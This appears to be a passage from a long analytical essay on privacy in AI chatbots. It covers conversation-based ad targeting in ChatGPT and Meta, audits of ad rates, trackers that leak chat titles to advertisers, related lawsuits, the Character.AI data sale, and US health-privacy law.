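PPC Land's *OpenAI adds custom audiences to ChatGPT ads as self-serve expands* (2026) reports that ChatGPT advertising went from a closed trial with a minimum spend of $200,000 to a service open to any American business in about three months. OpenAI was also starting to let advertisers target lists of people they supply. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, an advertiser can bid more for people on its list if at least 25,000 of them match ChatGPT users, but it can't see who matched. These lists bring in facts that users never told ChatGPT. For instance,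 a shop that sells baby clothes knows which of its customers have recently started buying them.

OpenAI revised its ad policies seven times between March and November. Some revisions only clarified the text, but the April one moved a boundary that had been described to users two months earlier. Nissenbaum's presumption in favour of established norms shouldn't apply to a company's advertising rules, because the company that writes them is an interested party and can change them at any time.

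### Meta and the problem of proxies

Since 16 December 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which ads and other content to show them. Users can't opt out. Meta says it excludes conversations about health and other sensitive topics.

This exclusion is better than OpenAI's placement rules in one respect. It limits what the company may use, so a conversation about diabetes should not affect the ads the user sees later. But it works only if Meta's software recognises that a conversation is about health.

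Suppose someone asks the assistant for ideas for a bake sale on World Diabetes Day. The software could file the conversation under charity events or baking, but people who organise such events are more likely than others to have diabetes or a relative who has it. Interest in the event is therefore a proxy, a harmless-looking signal that stands in for sensitive health information.

This can happen without anyone intending it. If people who discussed the event often click on ads for glucose monitors, an ad system that learns from clicks may show them more of those ads, even if no variable in the system is called "diabetes" and no employee has thought about the connection. The pregnant user's request for a low-impact class and her question about cheese could affect which ads she sees in the same way. OpenAI's system has the same problem because it selects ads partly by their expected outcomes.

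Almost any topic can be a proxy for something sensitive, so a longer list of forbidden topics can't solve this problem. It would be better for the company to compare the ads shown to people with and without a condition, in a group that has agreed to take part, and remove signals that produce a large difference. Dong and colleagues did something similar when they changed a user's income and checked whether the agent chose a different product. However, the company would need health information about the participants to make this comparison.

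Before Meta's change took effect, 36 organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, to investigate Meta and make it suspend the plan. They made the request in EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), dated 30 October. The groups argued that people reasonably expect their chats with an assistant not to be used for advertising. They pointed out that Meta launched its assistants in September 2023 but did not announce this use until October 2025. They also argued that a 2020 FTC order required Meta to assess the privacy risks of any new practice. They wanted companies to get opt-in consent before using adults' chats for advertising and to stop using minors' chats for it.

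The complaint about timing is the strongest under contextual integrity. People had two years to get used to confiding in the assistant before Meta told them about a purpose that might have made them more careful. The letter is weaker on health, because the groups warn that chats reveal mental health concerns but don't discuss Meta's exclusion of health topics. They could have answered Meta's best defence directly by arguing that the exclusion can't catch proxies for those topics.

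### What audits have found

Outsiders can check some of these claims by using a chatbot and recording the ads. Emma Lurie and colleagues did this in *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August 2026 and summarised in Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They created 91 simulated accounts representing people from different income and racial groups. More than 127,000 conversations produced 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, fewer than three ads per hundred conversations.

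Accounts associated with lower incomes saw more ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of median household income. If two accounts differed by $50,000, the richer one would have about 36% of the poorer one's odds (0.98⁵⁰). Lurie and colleagues can't say why. Advertisers may have targeted particular groups, or the simulated conversations may have differed.

SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports a much higher rate. The marketing-software firm collected answers to 50,006 commercial prompts in July 2026 and found ads on 25.9% of them. In the healthcare category, the rate was 28.69% in ChatGPT and 2.64% in AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

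The healthcare figure isn't evidence that OpenAI breaks its own rules. Search Engine Journal explains that SE Ranking chose commercial prompts and didn't publish the list. Its healthcare prompts may resemble "best electric toothbrush" more than "I've just been diagnosed". The comparison with Google is also rough, because it relies on a different set of prompts that the firm collected three weeks earlier.

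Neither study shows whether ads appear when users talk about their own illnesses, or whether an illness mentioned in one conversation affects the ads in a later one. An audit could test both using pairs of simulated accounts. The accounts in each pair would make the same shopping request, but only one would also disclose an illness. A day later, both would ask the same neutral question, and the researchers would compare the ads.

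Such an audit needn't be large. If 300 conversations with a disclosed illness produced no ads, the true rate of ads in such conversations would very probably be below 1%, since the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is about 3 ÷ 300. Testing whether the disclosure affects later ads would take many more conversations, because ads can differ for many other reasons. SE Ranking found that 14% of the ads it collected were no closer in topic to their own prompt than to a random one.

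### How a classifier's errors are traded off

All these exclusions depend on software that can recognise a sensitive conversation. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that a language model can do this reliably across billions of personal questions. OpenAI's policy gives no error rates, but Microsoft's *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives some details of the software that chooses ads in Copilot, the company's assistant.

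Its "Opportunity Gate" decides whether to show ads at all. Fixed rules enforce requirements such as privacy, and a trained model then judges whether an ad would help the user. To train the model, Microsoft had people label 30,000 conversations according to written guidelines. GPT-5 wrote an explanation for each label, and a further check removed the examples whose explanations contradicted the label or the guidelines. The model learned first from these explanations and then by reinforcement learning, with the following rewards:

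| Correct decision | Model shows an ad | Model shows no ad |
|---|---|---|
| Show an ad | 1 | −1 |
| Show no ad | −2 | 1 |

An unwanted ad costs twice as much as a missed opportunity. That sounds cautious, but it is possible to calculate how cautious it is. Let p be the probability that an ad is suitable. Showing one earns p − 2(1 − p) on average, and showing none earns (1 − p) − p. The model does better by showing an ad whenever:

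> 3p − 2 > 1 − 2p, or p > 0.6

So the best strategy under this reward is to show an ad even when there is a 39% chance that it doesn't belong. If c is the penalty for an unwanted ad, the model should show an ad when the probability that it belongs is above (1 + c) ÷ (3 + c). A designer who wanted the model to be 99% sure before showing an ad would need a penalty of 197 instead of 2. A low threshold may be fine in a chat about make-up, but it would be a poor choice in a chat about a miscarriage.

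Zuo and colleagues report only how the error rates changed relative to GPT-5 working from written instructions. Together, though, their figures imply the approximate rates themselves:

| Model | Shows an ad when it shouldn't | Shows an ad when it should |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with instructions | 12% | 95% |
| Microsoft's model, trained on explanations only | 3% | 79% |
| The same model after reinforcement learning | 7% | 95% |

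The model trained only on explanations showed the fewest unwanted ads, but Microsoft preferred the last model because it missed fewer opportunities to show wanted ads, even though it showed more than twice as many unwanted ones. In a 20-day trial in Copilot, the full system increased the share of occasions with ads by 74% and revenue per mille, a standard advertising measure, by 22%.

These error rates can't be applied directly to health conversations. In Zuo and colleagues' example, a user asks which shade of concealer would suit her, and the right decision is to show no ad because she wants information and isn't shopping. They don't report a separate error rate for health conversations, and the fixed rules may block many of those before they reach the model. A company that took health seriously would publish that rate separately and penalize those errors much more heavily, since most of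 the conversations in an overall average are about subjects like cosmetics and holidays.

### Whether anything has flowed

OpenAI tells users that it keeps their conversations private from advertisers. If the yoga studio never learns who saw its ad or why, one could argue that no information has flowed. OpenAI has the same conversation before and after it chooses the ad, and the advertiser sees only totals. A magazine doesn't violate its readers' privacy by printing an ad for prams beside an article on pregnancy, and a pharmacist doesn't violate a customer's privacy by responding to a question about morning sickness by pointing to the ginger tea.

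The comparison with a magazine is incomplete because the magazine matches its ads to an article, without any information about the reader, while ChatGPT matches them to what a particular user has just said about herself. The pharmacist is a closer comparison, but the pharmacist's customer came to buy a remedy, and the gym user only wanted to move a class.

Information can also flow within one organisation. If a hospital's doctors gave their notes to its marketing office, patients would object even though the notes had never left the building. OpenAI says that its ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and offers this as a reason to trust the model's answers. But a separate ad system still has to receive some information about the conversation to match an ad to it.

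The case that advertising involves an information flow is even stronger when the ads are personalised. OpenAI's settings let users view and delete the "topics" that it uses to make ads more relevant. If one of those topics came from a conversation about pregnancy, information has flowed from the conversation into an advertising profile, creating a new record about the user for a new purpose, even if no advertiser ever reads it. A partner or colleague who sees an ad for maternity leggings on the user's screen may also conclude that the user is pregnant.

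The advertiser also benefits from the fact without learning it. The studio pays to reach people in the user's situation, and the company that knows her situation matches her to the ad. She may know even less about the match than the studio does, since she may not know that the studio described the people it wanted to reach.

Choosing an ad from a conversation is better seen as an information flow, though often an acceptable one. Few people would mind an ad for running shoes below a question about running shoes, because the ad serves their purpose in asking. But if someone mentions her pregnancy to explain a change of class, using it to choose an ad doesn't serve her purpose. If contextual integrity included use as a sixth parameter, as Datta proposed, it wouldn't matter how OpenAI divides its systems, because the use has changed whichever department holds the data.

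### What a click reveals

The argument that advertisers learn nothing about individuals is much weaker once the user clicks. Suppose the studio runs an ad for "prenatal yoga in the first trimester" and the pregnant user clicks on it. The link can include labels the studio chose to identify the ad, so the studio can tell that this visitor came from the first-trimester campaign. If she books a class, the studio can connect her name and email address with that campaign. It then has good reason to think that she is pregnant, even though OpenAI hasn't sent it her conversation.

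A click does not prove that she is pregnant, because she may be booking for a sister, or the ad may be one of those that have little to do with the conversation. The studio would have learned as much if she had found the class through a search engine and booked it. But then she would have looked for a prenatal class herself, whereas here OpenAI's software showed her the ad after she mentioned a pregnancy for another reason.

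Information also goes back to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* explains that the company adds a code called "oppref" to the link. If the studio has installed OpenAI's tracker, the tracker stores the code in a cookie and reports what the visitor does next. OpenAI's guide for website developers, *Measurement Pixel*, lists "appointment_scheduled" as one of the standard events. OpenAI can therefore learn that someone who clicked on an ad for prenatal yoga then booked a class.

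The tracker can also recognise people without the code. By default, it detects contact details that visitors type into forms on the advertiser's site and sends them to OpenAI in hashed form. Hashing turns an email address into a string of characters that can't easily be converted back. But the same address always produces the same string, so OpenAI, which has its registered users' email addresses, can hash those addresses and look for matches.

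OpenAI says it doesn't currently use the tracker's data to personalise anything for individual users, and that it will respect an opt-out if this changes. A website can also stop the tracker from reporting until the visitor consents, but the developer has to set this up, because reporting is on by default. The user could avoid the code by typing the studio's address into her browser instead of clicking the ad. For some advertisers, though, OpenAI also counts bookings made within a day by people who saw the ad but didn't click it.

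## Disclosures that leave through the website or the company

OpenAI's tracker sends data from advertisers' websites to OpenAI. Chatbots' own websites also contain third-party trackers, code from advertising and analytics companies that can send a user's disclosures to Google or Meta. A reference monitor that checks an agent's tool calls would not catch these transfers, because the user's browser makes them, not the agent.

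### How a chat title reaches an advertising company

Trackers usually report the title and address of each page a visitor opens. In an online shop, the title might be "Prams and pushchairs". On a chatbot's website, each conversation is a page of its own, and its title sums up what the user said. For the user who is eleven weeks pregnant and wants to move her gym class, the process could go like this:

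1. She creates an account. A tracker copies her email address from the form and sends it to the company that runs the tracker, often in hashed form.
2. She types her request, and the chatbot's software writes a title for the conversation, such as "Gym change during pregnancy".
3. The website lists the title among her past chats and also makes it the title of the page, which appears on the browser tab.
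4. When she next opens the conversation, the website registers a new page view, and the tracker reads the title as it would on any other page.
5. The tracker sends the title with a cookie, a small file that identifies her browser. If the same cookie accompanied her email address, the company can link the pregnancy to her.

In May 2026, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues tested whether 42 chatbot services sent conversation data to trackers (*Penny for Your Prompts*, 2027). They opened accounts, sent an ordinary prompt and a more sensitive one, and switched between the two conversations while recording everything the browser sent. Twenty-one services sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent users' prompts word for word. Both counts include iAsk twice, once as an education tool and once for its "companion" mode.

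Thirteen of the 21 were general-purpose chatbots, and 11 of those also sent the user's email address to a tracker. In eight cases, the same company received both the address and the conversation data. In six of those eight, the researchers could see how the company might link the two, because they arrived either in one request or in separate requests with the same identifier.

Some websites expose the prompt itself, which reveals more than a title. You.com puts the prompt in the page's address, so any tracker that records addresses receives it. Writesonic and ZenoChat use Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay tool that records page content so that developers can see how people use the site. Clarity copied the prompt from the text box before the chatbot had written a title.

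In a second experiment, Bekos and colleagues used a modified browser that logs which script reads which part of a page. They tested nine general-purpose chatbots that had sent titles or prompts in the first experiment. Six sent them again as soon as the user submitted a prompt, and all nine did when the user opened an earlier conversation. On Writesonic, deleting a conversation sent its title to Google again. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had also sent titles in the first experiment but no longer had the trackers by the second.

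The seven health chatbots sent the least, with a title, prompt or email address in about 3% of their requests to trackers, compared with about 24% for education chatbots. Only one of the seven, iAsk's companion mode, sent any conversation data. It sent Google an unhashed email address and a prompt that began "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately". The number of requests is a poor measure of harm, because one request like that reveals more about a person than a hundred titles about homework do.

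Website owners got used to sharing page titles through trackers when the titles described their own goods. On a chatbot's website, the titles contain what users say about themselves, so the same tracker shares a different type of information. Bekos and colleagues think many companies overlooked this.

The company that runs the website is best placed to apply a norm here, because it writes the titles and chooses the trackers. It could show every tracker the title "Chat" and keep the descriptive title for the user's list, as long as it also hid that list from session-replay tools. TheLawGPT, a legal chatbot, changed its tracker's settings after the researchers reported the problem. Tracker makers could also stop collecting titles from chatbot websites by default. The user can do much less, since nothing on the page shows that the title has been sent anywhere.

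### What each study could detect

Two other studies from 2026 looked for the same kind of transfer with different methods. In April, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) sent the prompt "pregnancy test near me" to 20 chatbots for *Tracking Conversations*. Three of them (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable parts of the conversation, including the chatbot's reply, to Microsoft Clarity. Genspark also put the whole prompt into a request for a Google map. It could have looked up the places on its own server and asked Google only for a map of their coordinates.

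The other study, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, came in September from IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Spain. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined nine services, including both websites and Android apps. Every service used at least one outside advertising or tracking company.

| Study | Services | What the researchers varied or did | What left for outside companies |
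|---|---|---|---|
| Jazlan and colleagues | 20 websites | Sent one prompt and recorded until the reply was complete | Chat addresses or identifiers from 15, readable conversation text from 3 |
| Bekos and colleagues | 42 websites | Sent two prompts, moved between the chats and accepted cookies | Titles from 21, verbatim prompts from 9 |
| Oliveira and colleagues | 9 websites and 8 Android apps | Compared cookie choices, subscription levels and sharing settings | Chat addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots from 6 websites and 3 apps |

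The fractions in the last column can't be compared directly because they count different things. A chat's address, for example, is usually a string of random characters that reveals nothing about pregnancy unless whoever receives it can open the chat.

Each method also misses some transfers. Jazlan and colleagues stopped recording after the first reply, so they would miss a conversation title that leaves when the user returns. This may be why they found no words from the prompt leaving ChatGPT or Grok, whereas Bekos and colleagues found titles leaving both. But Jazlan and colleagues decompressed the recorded data before searching it, and they found SeaArt and ChatOn sending prompts to Clarity. Neither is among the nine services that Bekos and colleagues list as sending prompts. The websites may have changed between the two studies, but Bekos and colleagues could also have missed some services.

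Bekos and colleagues tested from the eastern United States and accepted all cookies, so their results don't show what happens to people who refuse. LeakyLM, an earlier report from the IMDEA researchers, compared accepting and refusing cookies on four assistants. Refusing optional cookies stopped Claude from setting Meta's cookie and from forwarding data to 11 advertising and analytics services. Anthropic, which makes Claude, did that forwarding from its own servers, where a browser's ad blocker can't stop it. Even when users refused, Intercom, a customer-support tool, received the address of the open conversation about every two minutes. For free users who were logged in, ChatGPT sent the conversation's title to Google Analytics whether they accepted or refused optional cookies.

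Claude's settings also show that a company can write a rule for each field. According to LeakyLM, Anthropic configured Meta's tracker to accept the user's email address but not the conversation title. But Jazlan and colleagues found that Claude's page title, with a keyword from the prompt, reached Intercom, which provides a support tool. So the rule for Meta didn't extend to Intercom, although Intercom had no more need than Meta for information about a pregnancy test.

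A chat's address is much more sensitive when anyone with the link can read the conversation. LeakyLM reports that this was true of all chats by Grok users who weren't logged in. When a user shared a Grok conversation and had accepted cookies, TikTok's tracker also received text from the messages. The researchers show that tracking companies could read these chats, but have no evidence that any company opened the links.

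Private modes may offer users some protection. Jazlan and colleagues tested the seven chatbots with a private mode and found no conversation data or user identities going to outside companies. But LeakyLM warns that the transfers it describes also affected people who used private modes. The April study started recording only after a private chat had begun, so it would have missed anything sent before that.

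### The lawsuits and the defence of consent

In May 2026, a Californian ChatGPT user named Amargo Couture sued OpenAI in federal court on behalf of users across the United States. Bursor & Fisher's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that as users typed their queries, OpenAI sent the topics to Meta and Google. Couture says her queries concerned her health and finances, though the complaint's worked example is a question about who won the Super Bowl.

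According to the complaint, Meta could identify people without an email address. If someone was logged in to Facebook in the same browser, Meta's cookie contained their Facebook ID, which leads to a profile with a name. Google allegedly received a hashed email address. The lawyers use the wrong word when they claim Google can "decrypt" it, but Google could match it the way OpenAI matches the addresses its own tracker collects.

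The measurements support part of this account. Bekos and colleagues recorded ChatGPT sending titles to Meta and email addresses to Google, and LeakyLM recorded titles going to Google Analytics. Neither study shows that Meta or Google used a title to choose an advertisement, which the complaint also alleges.

OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports the company's argument that Couture consented to its terms and privacy policy, which state that information about users' use, "including their prompts, may be disclosed to third parties". Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026) adds that the motion relies on wording about vendors and service providers, and that OpenAI wanted a hearing on 5 October. Nobody appears to have reported a ruling by early December.

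The argument may succeed in court, but it is weak under contextual integrity. A user who reads that her prompts may go to service providers will probably think of the companies that store them. She has little reason to expect a summary of her health question to reach a company that sells advertising. Other chatbots' policies can mislead even careful readers. Jazlan and colleagues found that ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark each named some recipients of users' data but left out Microsoft Clarity, which was receiving the text of conversations.

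To rely on its terms as consent, a company also has to show that users had a fair chance to see them. In August, a federal judge in California found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens didn't give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The ruling concerned a clause about where users may sue, not consent to data sharing, and OpenAI's screens may be clearer.

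Two similar cases ended before any judge considered the merits. p4sc4l's *When a user communicated with ChatGPT* reports that the plaintiff in Lim v. OpenAI withdrew the suit on 13 May, the day Couture filed hers. In the other case, David Noel sued Meta, Google and the search assistant Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity shared full and partial transcripts with the other two companies, even in its Incognito mode. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026), Noel withdrew the case on 1 May but may file it again. Perplexity had removed Meta's tracker by 3 April, three days after the suit began. In a comparable case about an online pharmacy, a judge let the claim over Meta's tracker proceed in June, as Bloomberg Law's *Express Scripts Loses Bid to Dismiss Meta Pixel Wiretap Suit* (2026) reports.

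Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a different suit against OpenAI, which two ChatGPT users filed in September 2026. They allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

Human review is sometimes appropriate. A hospital may let auditors read patients' records to check the quality of care, provided the auditors keep the records confidential and see only what they need. If the allegation is true, OpenAI could have set similar conditions by removing names before sending chats for review, holding back the most intimate ones, and telling users about the reviewers before they started typing. A reviewer at another company can't undo OpenAI's decision to send a chat, even by keeping it confidential.

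### When a whole store of conversations changes hands

A bankruptcy can transfer years of conversations at once, whereas a tracker sends them piece by piece. Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) that Character.AI, a service where people talk with AI companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Many users treat these companions as friends or partners, so the stored chats probably include things they have told nobody else.

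Forty-two attorneys general of US states and territories objected to a sale of these chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). A buyer nevertheless won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million. Under the terms in the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. The sale still needs the court's approval.

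There is a reasonable case for transferring the chats when the service is sold. Someone who has talked to the same companion for two years may want it to remember them, and deleting the chats would prevent that. If the buyer uses the chats only to continue those conversations, their purpose stays the same even though the recipient has changed.

That argument doesn't cover other uses. A buyer that used old chats to target advertisements or train an unrelated product would break the condition under which people confided in their companions. The argument also doesn't cover people who stopped using the service long ago. They have no conversation to continue, and their chats would go to the buyer only because Character.AI had kept them.

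Age is a crude way to decide whose chats move. Minors deserve more protection, especially since Character.AI had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it. But an adult's account of an abusive marriage or a suicide attempt can be just as sensitive as anything a teenager writes. The terms may also treat a 19-year-old who confided in a companion at 16 as an adult, in which case those earlier chats would move too.

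Character.AI had the best opportunity to apply a norm, well before the auction. It could have deleted old chats on a schedule, leaving less to sell. It could also have asked each adult whether to transfer or erase their history. A company in bankruptcy has a reason not to ask, because it owes creditors money and the data may raise the sale price.

The court can still impose conditions on the sale, such as limiting the buyer to running the existing service and requiring it to delete the chats of anyone who doesn't return within a few months. The buyer could also accept those limits voluntarily. The attorneys general can press for them but can't impose them. The AI companions that received the disclosures can't affect the terms, even if their developers trained them to keep secrets.

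## How US law treats inferred health data

The United States has no general privacy law that binds every company. If a user tells her household agent that she is pregnant, or the agent infers it, her legal protection depends on which company holds the information, what the company does with it and which state she lives in.

### Why HIPAA usually doesn't apply

HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, applies to health care providers, insurers, claims processors and the contractors that handle patients' information for them. If a woman tells her midwife's office that she is pregnant, HIPAA protects that information, but it usually doesn't if she tells a consumer AI assistant, because the company that runs the assistant isn't in any of these groups.

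HIPAA can cover an assistant that a hospital offers to its patients, because the developer then works as the hospital's contractor. If a patient instead connects her hospital records to a consumer assistant such as ChatGPT, HIPAA still covers the hospital's records but generally not the copy that the assistant receives.

Washington's legislature found that residents expect HIPAA to protect their health data, but the law doesn't cover many apps and websites. In *Your Phone Knows You're at the Doctor, and Data Brokers Do, Too*, Scaturro and Zenda (2026) describe a leukaemia patient, Chris McQueen, who saw phone ads for fake cancer cures during visits to the oncologist. HIPAA doesn't cover a phone's location data, so a data broker (a company that trades in information about people) can combine that data with other records, infer an illness and sell the inference.

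Several other rules can reach such companies:

| Rule | Does an inference count? | What consent is needed? | Who can sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes, in past cases | No fixed rule, but companies must keep their promises | The FTC |
| Health Breach Notification Rule | Yes, according to the FTC | The user's authorisation, or else the company must report a breach | The FTC |
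| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Yes, explicitly | Separate consents to collect and to share, and a signature to sell | The state and individuals |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Yes, if it helps to build a profile | Mostly a right to opt out, with consent for unexpected purposes | The state, and individuals only after some data breaches |
| Utah's mental health chatbot law | Probably | Most sharing is banned, with a few exceptions | The state |
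| California's eavesdropping law | No, it protects the conversation itself | Consent from everyone in the conversation | The state and individuals |

### The FTC's cases and its breach rule

The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, which applies to many companies that HIPAA doesn't cover. In 2023 it enforced the ban against two health services that had given users' data to advertising companies.

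GoodRx offers discounts on prescription drugs. According to the FTC's complaint, GoodRx promised not to share health information with advertisers but sent Facebook, Google and others details of users' drugs and conditions. It also uploaded lists of people who had bought particular drugs to Facebook so it could show them ads. GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and to stop sharing health information for advertising.

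The FTC's case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service, is more relevant to inference. BetterHelp gave Facebook and other companies its users' email addresses, partly in hashed form. The FTC treated the addresses as health information because an address from a counselling service suggests that its owner has sought counselling. This reasoning resembles contextual integrity because the meaning of the address depended on where it came from. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds.

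These orders bind only the companies named in them. Scaturro and Zenda report that the FTC also told a data company to stop selling location data collected when people visited hospitals, dialysis clinics or abortion clinics, but little prevents other companies from selling the same kind of data. The FTC's power is strongest when a company has broken a promise. If an assistant's operator openly says it uses health conversations for advertising, the FTC will find it harder to accuse the operator of deception, but could still argue that the practice is unfair.

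The Health Breach Notification Rule covers companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records, meaning electronic records that can draw health information from several sources and are managed mainly for the individual. A "breach" includes a disclosure the user didn't authorise as well as a theft by hackers. The company must notify the people affected and the FTC, and in larger breaches the news media. The FTC brought its first case under the rule against GoodRx.

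The FTC amended its Health Breach Notification Rule in 2024 to clarify that it covers health apps. The agency explained in its commentary that health information can include conclusions drawn from location or recent purchases. An assistant that combines hospital records with data from a fitness app could well be keeping a personal health record. It is less clear whether a household agent that only remembers its user's pregnancy is keeping one. The rule mainly concerns notification, so the gym's staff may have read the note before the user hears about it.

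### Washington's law on health data

The Washington State Legislature wrote the *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) for companies that HIPAA does not cover. It protects personal information that identifies someone's past, present or future physical or mental health. The definition includes health facts that a company derives from non-health information, such as "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data".

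The definition of "collect" is just as important, because it includes inferring, retaining and otherwise processing health data. A company that infers a pregnancy has therefore collected health data, even if nobody told it about the pregnancy. This closes a gap in contextual integrity, where an inferred fact has no obvious sender.

In the earlier example, the cheese question and the change of yoga class are not health data merely because pregnant people often make such requests. They become health data once the company uses them to associate the user with a pregnancy. The same words can therefore be ordinary booking information in one system and health data in another, which is similar to adding use as a sixth parameter of contextual integrity.

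The definition probably covers wrong guesses too. Although a false conclusion doesn't strictly "identify" someone's health status, the clause on inferences also applies when a company processes information to "associate" a person with a condition. A company that records a woman as pregnant has made that association even if she is not. A reading that excluded wrong guesses would not protect the people they harm.

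A company may collect health data only with consent for a specified purpose, or as needed to provide something the person requested. Sharing the data with another company requires separate consent, unless the sharing is needed to fulfil the request. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, so OpenAI's main defence in the lawsuit over ChatGPT's trackers would not work under these rules.

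Selling health data requires a signed document that names the buyer, describes the data and the purpose, and expires after a year. The seller can't refuse service to people who don't sign. Few people would sign such a form for an advertiser, so the rule comes close to a ban. However, the definition of a sale excludes transfers in a merger or bankruptcy that comply with the rest of the Act, so a buyer of an entire chatbot company would not need a signature from each user.

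The Act also lets people see their health data, get a list of the companies that received it, and have it deleted. A company that receives a deletion request must pass it on to those recipients, who must delete their copies too. Deletion from backups can take up to six months.

A violation of the Act counts as a violation of Washington's Consumer Protection Act, so both the state attorney general and individuals can sue. But individuals must show an injury to their "business or property". A user who was only embarrassed when the gym's staff learned of her pregnancy might have no claim, although embarrassment is one of the most common harms from this kind of disclosure.

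Other states give inferred health data less protection. Virginia, for example, requires permission to process a "mental or physical health diagnosis", according to Consumer Reports' *Companies Continue to Share Health Data* (2024). A company could argue that an 82% chance of pregnancy, calculated from a question about cheese and a change of class, isn't a diagnosis.

### California's test of what people expect

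The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) covers personal information in general. It applies to for-profit companies that do business in the state and meet at least one of three thresholds. The California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*, a public guide updated in August 2026, lists the thresholds as having annual revenue above $25 million, dealing in the data of at least 100,000 residents or households, or earning at least half of revenue from selling personal data. The company behind a popular assistant will meet at least one threshold, but a neighbourhood gym probably won't.

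An inference counts as personal information if a company draws it to create a profile of someone's characteristics. *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022) concludes that people have a right to see inferences a company has generated internally, unless an exception applies. The statute's definition of an inference includes "assumptions", so a wrong guess also counts. An agent that uses a guess about pregnancy to answer one question and then discards it has probably not created a profile. If it saves "probably pregnant" in its memory, the user can ask to see that note.

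If a company infers from a user's question about cheese that she is pregnant, she may not be able to have that inference deleted under California law. The state's privacy regulations define a request to know as covering information collected "about" a person, but a request to delete covers only information collected "from" that person. The company could argue that it collected the question from her but generated the inference itself. She can ask the company to correct the inference if it is false. Washington's right to deletion covers any health data concerning the person, including inferences.

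California law is also less clear than Washington's about whether inferred health facts get special protection. The regulations define sensitive information to include information "collected and analyzed concerning a consumer's health", and people can tell a company to limit how it uses such information. The definition doesn't mention inferences about health, but it does exclude inferences from neural data, a category that includes brain measurements, so one could argue that it covers health inferences because it doesn't exclude them. Even then, the user has to object before the protection applies, whereas in Washington the company has to ask first.

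The most interesting rule applies to all personal information. The regulations of CPPA (2026), California's privacy agency, limit companies to purposes that people reasonably expect, or to other disclosed purposes that are compatible with the context of collection. This is purpose limitation, and the factors that determine what people expect resemble the parameters of contextual integrity:

| Factor in the regulations | Closest part of contextual integrity |
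|---|---|
| The relationship between the person and the company | The context and the roles within it |
| The type, nature and amount of information | Information type |
| The source of the information and how the company obtained it | Sender and transmission principle |
| What the company clearly told the person about its purpose | Transmission principle |
| Whether the involvement of other companies is apparent | Recipient |

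Under these rules, an online shop can give a customer's address to a delivery company, because the customer can see why the delivery company needs it. A user may not expect a company to use information she gave for one product in another of its products. This weakens an assistant operator's argument that no information has flowed when its own ad system uses a conversation. The company's use must also be necessary and proportionate, given the minimum information the purpose requires and the harm the use could cause. If a purpose fails these tests, the company needs the user's consent, which she can normally withdraw.

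California has started to apply purpose limitation to how companies use data internally. The California Attorney General's *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) announced letters asking large retailers, grocers and hotels how they use personal data, including inferences, to set prices for individual customers. For example, a shop could infer that a customer is pregnant and charge her more for a pram. The letters opened an inquiry and don't establish that any company broke the law.

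California's new rules on automated decisions give people rights over decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care, but explicitly exclude advertising. The right to opt out of data "sharing" covers transfers of data to other companies for ads based on activity across different websites. An assistant that chooses an ad based on its own conversations may not transfer any data, so this right may not apply. Purpose limitation is therefore the more useful rule for such ads.

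The CCPA lets individuals sue only after certain data breaches, so they depend on the attorney general and the privacy agency to enforce its other protections. Much of the recent enforcement has concerned opt-outs, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Privacy Updates Q1 2026* (2026). The agency also lets people request deletion of their data from every registered data broker at once, and CalPrivacy's *Annual Report 2025* notes that browsers must offer an opt-out signal from January 2027. Neither the deletion request nor the browser signal stops an AI assistant from building its own health profile of a user.

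### The Healthline settlement

California's clearest case about inferred illness involved Healthline, a website that publishes health articles. Its trackers sent advertising companies data showing which articles people were reading. One article was titled "Newly Diagnosed with HIV? Important Things to Know". Someone who reads it may be a nurse or a worried friend, but an advertiser could reasonably conclude that the reader has HIV.

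The attorney general accused Healthline of failing to honour opt-outs and of breaking the purpose limitation rule. Readers looking for information about an illness had little reason to expect the article's title to reach an advertiser. In July 2025 Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million without admitting liability. The San Francisco County Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2025) bars it from selling or sharing personal information together with anything, such as a title or web address, that reveals that the person is viewing a "diagnosed medical condition article".

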